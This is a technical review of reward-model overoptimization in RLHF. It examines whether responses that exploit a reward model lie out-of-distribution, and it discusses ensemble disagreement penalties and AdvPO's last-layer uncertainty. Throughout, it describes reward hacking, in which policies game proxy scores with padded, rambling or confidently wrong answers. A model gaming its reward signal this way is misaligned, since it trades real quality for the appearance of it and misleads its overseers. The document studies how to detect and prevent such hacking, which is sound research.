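# Whether responses that exploit a reward model look out-of-distribution to it

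## Reward models, overoptimization and what "out-of-distribution" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgments. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. People can compare perhaps a hundred thousand pairs of responses, while the reward model can score as many millions of responses as training requires. The language model being optimized is called the "policy".

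A reward model's scores are imperfect, and a policy that trains against them for long enough tends to find poor responses that score high. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The usual explanation is that the policy has moved to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. If so, some measurement on the reward model should detect these responses, and developers could filter them out. Such responses are usually called "out-of-distribution", but the term has at least four different meanings.

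### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from preference data. A labeller sees a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The standard recipe, which *RewardUQ* (2026) lays out before comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, turns scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

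Here r is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the labelled pairs. A pair ranked correctly by three points has a loss of about 0.05, and a pair ranked wrongly by three points has a loss of about 3.05, so large mistakes add far more to the average. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

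The loss depends only on differences between scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding ten points to every response's score leaves the fit unchanged, so no score is high or low in itself. The loss is also computed only on labelled responses. The reward model has to generalize to score any others, which include almost every response a policy can write.

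### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

Optimization normally begins from the SFT policy, a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the top one. Nothing about the policy's weights changes, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and researchers measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of how much likelier each response has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

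KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the responses the SFT policy might give are ranked by score, each has a place u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the chance of a response at u by that factor. The average log of the factor is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under this density, the average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

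The formula assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general it is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long free-form text, where repeats are rare.

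The other method is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does change the weights. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. A response is penalized if it has become much more likely than it was under the SFT policy. The ideal solution multiplies each response's SFT probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. When β is small, high scores can outweigh the SFT probabilities.

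### The rise and the fall

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because people have to judge fresh responses at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a synthetic setup that most later work copies. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score in each pair as the winner. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked both its score and the gold score.

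The proxy score climbed throughout. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain as

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had smaller β. The KL penalty did not raise the best gold score attainable at a given KL. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

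The pattern has held up elsewhere. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a paper mainly about penalizing disagreement among several reward models, reproduced it with open models and also with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gold gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. (A plain logarithm did nearly as well, at 99.0%.)

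### The off-support account

Ordinary noise in the proxy score doesn't explain why the gold score falls instead of just levelling off. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly picks those whose noise happens to be high, and Gao and colleagues calculate that each extra proxy point raises the gold score by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points on average. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so more optimization would always help a little.

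Gao and colleagues expected that the fall happens mainly because optimization pushes the responses out of the proxy's training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold weakens. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns that longer is always better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. This is the off-support account, in which overoptimization happens because the policy moves to responses that the preference data does not cover. Gao and colleagues ran no experiment to separate this explanation from its rivals, and they acknowledge that noise of some other shape could also produce a fall.

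Others have stated this less cautiously. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, write that as n grows, best-of-n selects more atypical responses from outside the reward model's training distribution, which score high through spurious correlations. In their example, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise presents reward hacking, the broader name for this kind of exploitation, as a shift into regions that the preference data constrains poorly. Liu and colleagues describe it both as optimization finding responses where the reward model's error is large and as a shift towards responses that were rare or absent in the data. The two descriptions differ, because a reward model can also make large errors on responses its data covers well, and optimization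 will find those too.

In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, missing coverage alone can explain why a policy loses its gains, but not why it ends up worse than the SFT policy it started from. A response that appears in no comparison is, on average, exactly as good as a random one, so a policy that drifted onto such responses would return to its starting quality. To end up worse, it has to land on responses that are bad in a particular way that the reward model scores highly.

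### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

**"Out-of-distribution" can mean that the training distribution could never produce the response.** This is the literal meaning of "off-support", and almost no response qualifies, because language models give nearly any string of text some tiny probability. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability density by a selection factor of n·u^(n−1), which is at most n, so it can only return responses the SFT policy could already produce. Gao and colleagues also drew their labelled pairs from that policy. Taken literally, the off-support account is therefore false of their best-of-n experiments, even though the gold score fell in them.

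"Out-of-distribution" can mean **a response that the training distribution rarely produces**, and this is the reading on which the account might be right. The proxies in the main experiments trained on 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses. The winner of a best-of-1,000 draw typically ranks in the top thousandth for its prompt by proxy score, and roughly 180 of the training responses would have ranked that high for theirs. At n = 60,000 the count is about three, so the training data does become very sparse as n grows. Reinforcement learning can go much further, to responses so improbable under the SFT policy that no dataset of realistic size would contain one.

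A response can be called out-of-distribution if it lies far from the training data in a network's representation. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and one can measure how far a new list lies from the training ones. But the network keeps only the features that helped with its task, so a new kind of input can still land close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing, because the dogs' representations fell among those of the cats.

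**"Out-of-distribution" can mean that the model is uncertain about a response.** Li and colleagues show that a model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and fail to be uncertain about unfamiliar ones. Image classifiers were uncertain about photographs containing several objects, even though the photographs came from the training distribution. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was tested on question-and-answer pairs from a different dataset. An uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 92% of these pairs. These models were all classifiers, and reward models may behave better, but networks do not always become uncertain when the input is strange.

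Writers on reward models often switch between meanings of "out-of-distribution". *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for instance, treats a response's distance from the SFT policy's responses, computed inside the reward model, as a measure of uncertainty. That might work, but it is a hypothesis about reward models and needs its own evidence.

### Ignorance and noise

Uncertainty is epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it is irreducible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

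In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty is label noise, which is substantial: Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. If two haiku are equally good, labellers will split between them however many are asked, and a reward model is correct to give each a 50% chance of winning. A probability near 50% therefore doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

To separate the two kinds, researchers usually compare several plausible models. If four reward models, trained on the same data from different random starts, all put the chance that A beats B at 0.5, their average is 0.5 and all of the uncertainty is label noise. If instead two put it at 0.05 and two at 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but about 0.5 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, which is the epistemic part. *RewardUQ* applies this idea by putting an interval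 around each score, which is wide where epistemic uncertainty is high. If the intervals for two responses do not overlap, the prediction about which is better counts as confident, and the benchmark separately counts predictions that are confident and false.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that such estimates normally measure how well the data identifies the best function the model can represent, and assume that this function is the right one. If it isn't, more data makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. They think this matters little for large neural networks, which can represent nearly any function. It may matter more in the gold-reward setup, because the smallest proxy is two thousand times smaller than the gold model it has to imitate. Gao and colleagues took the gentler fall with larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness, but it could also mean that larger proxies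 are more accurate on ordinary responses.

### Near or far, uncertain or confident

Distance from the preference data and uncertainty are therefore separate questions. An exploited response is one whose score is far above its true quality and which optimization has made more common, and it can fall anywhere on the grid. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk (about six minutes), and the longer and friendlier of two answers usually won in the preference data. The four invented responses below are all poor, but they all have a high average score.

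| | Reward model uncertain | Reward model confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the preference data** | An ordinary paragraph that gives the right time for a poached egg. Hardly any labelled pair turned on that mix-up, and the score swings from one retrained reward model to the next. | A warm, tidy paragraph that recommends twenty minutes. It reads like hundreds of winning answers, and every retrained reward model scores it high. |
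| **Far from the preference data** | A reply half in Basque and half in chemical notation. Nothing in the data resembles it, and the scores scatter. | A 6,000-word essay on eggs that never gives a time. No labelled answer was remotely as long, and every retrained reward model puts it near the top. |

If the off-support account is right, responses that exploit the reward model should mostly sit in the bottom row. They should lie farther from the preference data than good responses with equally high scores, and the gap between proxy and gold scores should widen with that distance. Labelling some of the optimized policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them should then close much of the gap. Defences that rely on uncertainty also need the reward model to be uncertain about these responses, which the off-support account does not imply.

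Those defences are built for cases like the Basque reply. They fail on the essay because the retrained models agree on its score, which leaves no uncertainty to penalize. The models agree because length pointed the same way in all their training data, and they all extend that trend. The essay still fits the off-support account because, like the length example of Gao and colleagues, it lies well outside the data, where its score is meaningless. So an uncertainty detector's failure to catch exploited responses is not by itself evidence against the account. A penalty on uncertainty would also catch the poached egg example, even though the policy stayed within the region the data covers, so the success of such a penalty is only weak evidence for the account.

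The twenty-minute egg is a hard case for the out-of-distribution account because the response isn't unusual, yet the reward model is confidently wrong about it. One such response proves little, since the account is about what causes most of the fall in gold score and allows for a few errors on familiar responses. If responses like this made up a large share of what optimization finds, there would be good reason to doubt the account. A test of the account is fair only if researchers choose the measure of distance before they look at the gold scores. Otherwise, a defender could reply that the data never compared six minutes with twenty, so the answer was "uncovered". By that definition every mistake is uncovered, and no result could count against the account.

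The gold-reward setup also makes this kind of error rarer than it is likely to be in practice, because its labels are correct by definition. Human labellers sometimes reward what only looks right, and a reward model trained on those labels would be confidently wrong about the responses its data covers best. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it, and they say their experiments leave out this source of overoptimization.

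## The view that exploited responses make reward models disagree

The usual way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to compare several reward models, which exposes exploited responses only if the models disagree about them. A simple argument that they should disagree starts with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts. All five have to rank the labelled pairs correctly, so they should agree about similar responses too, but nothing makes them agree about the rest. Similarly, curves fitted to the same few points nearly coincide among the points and spread apart beyond them. If exploited responses are far from the labelled ones, a response that one reward model overrates will usually get lower scores from the others, and the spread in scores will expose it.

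The argument works only if the models have different weaknesses, and there is some evidence that they do. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed and optimized against each one separately. Optimizing against the model with the worst validation loss did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with better losses did. So the exploitable flaws depended at least partly on the seed, and the usual check on held-out data did not reveal them.

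### Three ways to combine the scores

A group of reward models used together is called an ensemble. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of its k members into one reward:

mean optimization: R_mean = (1/k) · Σ r_i

worst-case optimization (WCO): R_WCO = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R_UWO = R_mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − R_mean)²

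The last sum, divided by k, is the variance of the members' scores, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Here are two invented responses with λ = 0.5:

| | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | UWO | WCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited response | 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sound response | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Two of the five members overrate the exploited response, which is enough to give it the higher mean. UWO and WCO both reverse the ranking. WCO works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it can score good responses too low, because it uses the lowest member's score even when that score is wrong.

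UWO resembles the lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. But UWO subtracts a variance, so the size of its penalty relative to the mean depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in the table doubled, the means would double and the variances would quadruple, and the exploited response's UWO would fall from 0.6 to −1.6. A λ that suits one ensemble may therefore penalize disagreement far too much or too little in another.

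### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and their proxy reward models, also from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The SFT policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In the noisy version, the researchers then flipped a quarter of the labels.

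Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and were trained on all the data. The seed changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. The researchers then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL, and PPO for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either case, but mean optimization did with noisy labels, where its gold score peaked and then fell.

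These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Win rates are clearer, so the next table shows how often the final response under each rule had a higher gold score than the response obtained with a single reward model. All of these comparisons use noisy labels.

| | Mean | UWO | UWO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7M reward models | 57.7% | 61.3% | 3.6 |
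| Best-of-12,500, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.4 |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.9 |

The last column matters most for the view that disagreement exposes exploited responses. Averaging several noisy estimates improves them whether or not their spread is informative, so only UWO's lead over the mean can count as evidence that it is. In best-of-n that lead is small, and most of the benefit comes from averaging. In PPO, averaging alone helps the smallest reward models little, and most of the benefit comes from the penalty. This fits the argument fairly well, since PPO can move the policy to responses that the SFT policy would almost never write, and the members should disagree more on those.

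PPO was also harder to control. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a small penalty coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it with no visible loss of performance, and a longer run of 10,000 steps stayed stable. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. This is probably the paper's best evidence for penalizing disagreement, because a strong KL penalty should have worked as well if UWO merely slowed the policy down.

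The sample responses give some idea of what the ensembles removed. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub for airlines. The WCO and UWO policies didn't ramble like this, but the WCO policy put the airport 43 miles away and the UWO policy put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One prompt proves little, and a policy this small may not have been able to give the right distance. Still, the penalty removed the padding and left a factual error of a kind that several reward models could easily all miss.

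Optimizing the mean score has also failed in later work with more varied judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems, using the average verdict of four language models from different developers as the reward. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the average verdict kept improving. One of the four judges was the model in training, so the judges were less independent than they appear. The experiment did not include a penalty for disagreement between them.

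### What the variance did during training

Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement directly by tracking the variance among the 44-million-parameter reward models during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started small, then almost tripled under mean optimization and rose only a little under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under mean optimization and about 20% under UWO (λ = 0.1). They take this as a hint that mean optimization exploits whichever models overestimate the reward, and that UWO's penalty prevents this.

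The result matches the argument's prediction, but it could have other explanations. Disagreement rose while the policy was getting worse, or at least while it was overoptimizing. The figures are averages over all the responses the policy was producing at the time, so they don't show that the responses with the most disagreement were the bad ones. Almost anything that changes steadily during training, such as response length, would show a similar correlation.

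A second problem is that label noise raised the variance before optimization began, when there were no exploited responses to find. This is reasonable, because wrong labels make the data less informative and leave the ensemble's members more room to differ. But a developer can't read high variance as a sign of exploitation without knowing what the variance was at the start.

Variance can also grow because scores grow. Suppose five reward models all rank responses perfectly but give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of true quality. The variance of their scores is 0.02 for a response of quality 1 and 0.06 for a response of quality 1.73. If the policy improves from the first response to the second, the variance triples even though no model has been exploited. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare exploited responses with good responses that have equally high scores.

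UWO's flat variance curve is even weaker evidence, because the policy was rewarded for keeping the variance down and would have done so whatever the variance measured. The comparison with the KL penalty is more useful than the variance curves for explaining why UWO's gold scores were better.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the link between disagreement and error in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and saved the policy's responses every ten steps. They compared the gap between proxy and gold scores with the variance of an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models. On a dataset of summaries, the variance did not rise steadily as the gap grew, and enlarging the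 ensemble to five members did not help.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small models had learned the preferences poorly. Another possible reason is that the policy was optimizing against the 7-billion-parameter proxy, not the ensemble. There is no particular reason to expect responses that exploit the proxy's errors to make three other models disagree. In the setup of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, the policy was optimizing against the same models whose variance rose.

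### Larger reward models

Coste and colleagues asked for replications with larger models, and the results so far are less encouraging. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five 8-billion-parameter reward models on four public preference datasets and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy started with a 14.6% win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by another language model.

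| | Step at which the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| UWO | 896 | 47.8% |
| WCO | 896 | 50.3% |

All three rules delayed the decline by 40%, but none of them clearly improved the best policy. The delay can't be due to the penalty on disagreement, because mean optimization has no such penalty and its win rate peaked at the same step. The three rules were baselines for a rival method, which reached 54.7%. Sun and colleagues give one figure per method, so gaps of a point or two may be chance. They also took λ = 0.5 from earlier work, and that value may not suit the score scale of their much larger reward models, so a better-tuned UWO might have done better.

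Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found a similar pattern in best-of-n. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in grade-school maths, and five reward models chose among them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, while choosing by either the minimum score or a penalized mean gave 13. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but how their scores were combined hardly mattered. The test was not very sensitive, since only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

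Their mathematics helps explain why averaging gets most of the benefit. Write each member's error on a response as c + u_i, where c is the part that all members share and u_i is the part peculiar to member i, and assume that all these parts are independent and vary around zero. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) · Var(u)

Disagreement depends only on u, the part of the error that averaging already shrinks. With five members, averaging removes 80% of the variance that comes from u. A penalty can act only on the remaining 20%, and it has no effect on c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal c, because a shared error looks exactly like a difference in true quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles, proving that averaging mitigates reward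 hacking and giving a rate at which it does so. That result supports averaging, but it does not require the spread of the scores to be informative about an individual response.

The penalty can still help if u is very uneven, tiny for most responses and huge for a few. The exploited response in the first table is one of those few. Even after averaging, the two members that overrate it pull its mean above that of the sound response. Whether optimization finds many such responses is an empirical question.

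### Whether disagreement means what the argument needs

The argument also assumes that reward models agree where the data constrains them. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten 2-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with the same settings. Their scores still varied widely for an ordinary response, a short, correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

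Part of that spread may be harmless. Training fixes only score differences, so each reward model can shift all its scores for a prompt up or down. Suppose four members give identical scores and a fifth scores every response to the Superman question five points lower. The variance is then 4, although all five rank the responses identically. WCO would use only the fifth member's scores. Afrin and Shihab show that such offsets inflate disagreement even after putting each member's scores on a common overall scale. A fairer test of the premise would compare the members' score differences between two responses.

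Banerjee and colleagues nonetheless think the variance is worth using. They changed PPO to hold the policy closer to its starting point on responses where the variance is high. The policies from 80 training runs with this rule had less varied gold scores than those from 80 runs without it. Their illustrative example is a choice among three options whose estimated rewards are noisy. Ignoring the variance left the policy worse than random choice in 39% of simulations, and using it cut this to 0.15%. But the worst option in their example also has the most uncertain estimate, so caution about uncertain options is bound to help. If the best option had been the most uncertain, the same caution would have steered the policy away from it. They also assume that errors are independent and average out to zero, which excludes shared mistakes.

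If reward models agree near their data and disagree elsewhere, their scores should spread more on unfamiliar material. Sun and colleagues checked this by giving their five reward models ordinary English chat and then five datasets from other domains: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The spread was about the same on all of them. The underlying language model was probably pretrained on plenty of mathematics and Chinese, so this material may have been new only relative to the preference data. But that explanation is also a problem for the argument, because reward models that start from one pretrained network share almost everything learned in pretraining, and a new seed for the last layer may not be enough to make them differ. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward-model training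 begins.

Weak evidence also suggests that disagreement can be high close to the training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) optimized three policies, whose earlier training had restrained them to different degrees, against each of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The policy that optimization harmed most had the highest average spread (2.09, against 1.80 for the one harmed least), though its responses lay slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data. This would support disagreement as a warning sign but count against the off-support account, though I would put little weight on it.

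The study compares only three policies. From the middle policy to the worst, the damage more than tripled, while the spread rose by only 3%. The measure of damage was also unstable, with swings into the millions for one policy.

The most direct evidence comes from Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then tested whether the two disagreed more on responses with low gold scores. On ordinary responses from the SFT policy, disagreement and gold score were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 on responses from a separate policy that had searched for text the two models scored very differently. The first reward model's scores were similar in both sets, so high scores alone don't explain the difference.

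Disagreement can therefore mark bad responses, at least extreme ones. The −0.70 should be interpreted cautiously, because the search looked for responses that the first model scored highly and the second did not. Among such responses, a large disagreement mostly means a low score from the second model, which should predict the gold score because that model was trained on gold labels. This is still useful, and it is roughly how WCO works. It also shows that the two models made different errors, which the argument requires.

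The argument depends on which set the responses from normal optimization resemble. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy against one reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. On test prompts, only 1.3% of them combined an above-average proxy score with a gold score about two standard deviations below average. At least in this setup, ordinary overoptimization seldom produced the extreme responses on which disagreement was informative. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, and they instead use disagreement to find bad responses for retraining the reward model.

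## The view that one reward model can measure its own ignorance

An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run as a single reward model, and its members may agree only because they started from the same network. Some researchers therefore estimate uncertainty from one reward model, based on how tightly its training data constrains the score of each response. They then subtract the uncertainty from the score, which comes with a guarantee if the estimate is good enough.

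### What a lower confidence bound guarantees

Write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the reward model's estimate and u for the uncertainty, all of which depend on the prompt and the response. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than κu:

|r* − r̂| ≤ κu for every response

Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r̂ − κu, and let π* be the policy with the highest average true reward. With E_π for the average over a policy's responses,

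E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − κu] (the true reward is at least r̂ − κu)

≥ E_π*[r̂ − κu] (no policy beats π̂ on this average)

≥ E_π*[r* − 2κu] (r̂ is at least r* − κu)

= E_π*[r*] − 2κ·E_π*[u]

So π̂ loses at most 2κ times the average uncertainty on the best policy's responses. If κ is 1 and u averages 0.3 on those responses, the loss is at most 0.6 points.

The result doesn't include the uncertainty on π̂'s own responses. By contrast, the loss of a policy that maximizes r̂ alone can reach κ times the sum of the uncertainty on the best policy's responses and the uncertainty on its own. Optimization can make the second uncertainty very large by finding responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. With the penalty, the preference data has to cover good responses but not every kind of bad response.

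All of this depends on the error bound. Singha (2026) explicitly assumes such a bound in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, whose experiments use gridworlds and simulated robots, not language models. Deriving one requires that the model be able to represent the true reward. As Liu and colleagues describe, a reward model usually ends in a weighted sum of features, 4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If some weighting of those features gives the true reward, more comparisons bring the estimated weights closer to that weighting, and standard statistics can supply κu.

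If no weighting matches the true reward, more data can make the model confidently wrong, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman warned. Suppose the twenty-minute egg answer scores 2, its true reward is −1, and u is 0.1 because the data contains hundreds of similar answers. The error is 3, so the bound holds only if κ is at least 30. With κ that large, the penalty would rule out almost anything slightly unfamiliar, including good answers.

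### AdvPO: uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). It starts from e(x, y), the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before its final layer for prompt x and response y. The score is φ̂·e, where φ̂ is the final layer's list of learned weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that e is reliable because it comes mostly from pretraining on large amounts of text, while φ̂ depends entirely on the preference data. In earlier work on other networks, retraining only the last layer on a small, clean dataset removed much of the reliance on spurious correlations, which suggests that the networks had already learned the useful features.

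The next step is to summarize the preference data in a matrix:

M_D = λI + Σ e·eᵀ

The sum runs over every chosen and rejected response, and the small term λI makes the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a new response is

U = b·√(eᵀ M_D⁻¹ e)

U is small if the training responses varied a lot in the direction of e, and large if they hardly varied in that direction. The constant b sets the overall scale.

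Suppose a reward model has only two features, length and quality, and its 1,000 training responses all have the value 1 on both. With λ = 1 and b = 1, a new response at (3, 3) has an uncertainty of 0.09, while one at (3, 0), long but worthless, has an uncertainty of 2.1. Length and quality always came together in the data, so no comparison shows how much each contributes to the reward, and the formula accounts for every possible split. It could therefore catch the 6,000-word essay about eggs, on which five retrained reward models might agree because they all split the reward between length and quality in the same way. But this works only if the network represents quality separately from length. Otherwise, the essay looks like (3, 3) and gets the lower uncertainty.

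Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error of the score is with high probability at most U plus a constant that covers error in the features themselves. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect how responses rank. But dropping it weakens the guarantee by twice the constant, and a policy could exploit the errors in the features that the constant covered.

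The method departs from the theorem in two more ways. The theorem needs b to be large enough to cover the true weights, but Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 based on how training goes. The matrix M_D also adds up responses one at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues show that comparisons inform the weights only through the difference between two responses' features. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, M_D would count length as thoroughly covered even though no comparison had tested it.

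### The adversarial objective

The obvious use of U is to subtract it from each response's score. AdvPO instead looks for the least favourable weights that are still plausible and trains the policy against those:

max over π, min over φ: E_π[φ·e] − E_ref[φ·e] − β·KL

Here φ can be any set of weights within the confidence region around φ̂, and "ref" stands for a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The inner problem has an exact solution. If g is the average e of the policy's responses minus the average e of the reference responses, then the minimum of the first two terms is

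φ̂·g − b·√(gᵀ M_D⁻¹ g)

This is a lower confidence bound on the policy as a whole. If two responses depart from the references in opposite directions, each would get a penalty on its own, but under AdvPO their departures cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, and they regard this as an advantage because too much pessimism stops a policy from improving. Bounding the policy as a whole also means that AdvPO can succeed without identifying any response that exploits the reward model, as long as it detects that the policy's average has drifted.

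### Whether this uncertainty tracks the error

Zhang and colleagues tested U in the same gold-reward experiment where ensemble variance had done poorly on summaries. They used one dataset of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit summaries, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. The proxies reached 69% accuracy on dialogue and 76% on summaries. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimization as possible.

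On both datasets, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. As with the ensemble variance curves, any quantity that grows steadily during training would show the same pattern. On the summaries, however, U stayed low between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores stayed close together, so it wasn't simply tracking the number of training steps. A Gaussian process, another standard way of estimating uncertainty, used the same features and rose sharply over those steps. But Zhang and colleagues say this comparison is a main reason they chose U over the Gaussian process, so U's good fit on this dataset is partly a result of selection.

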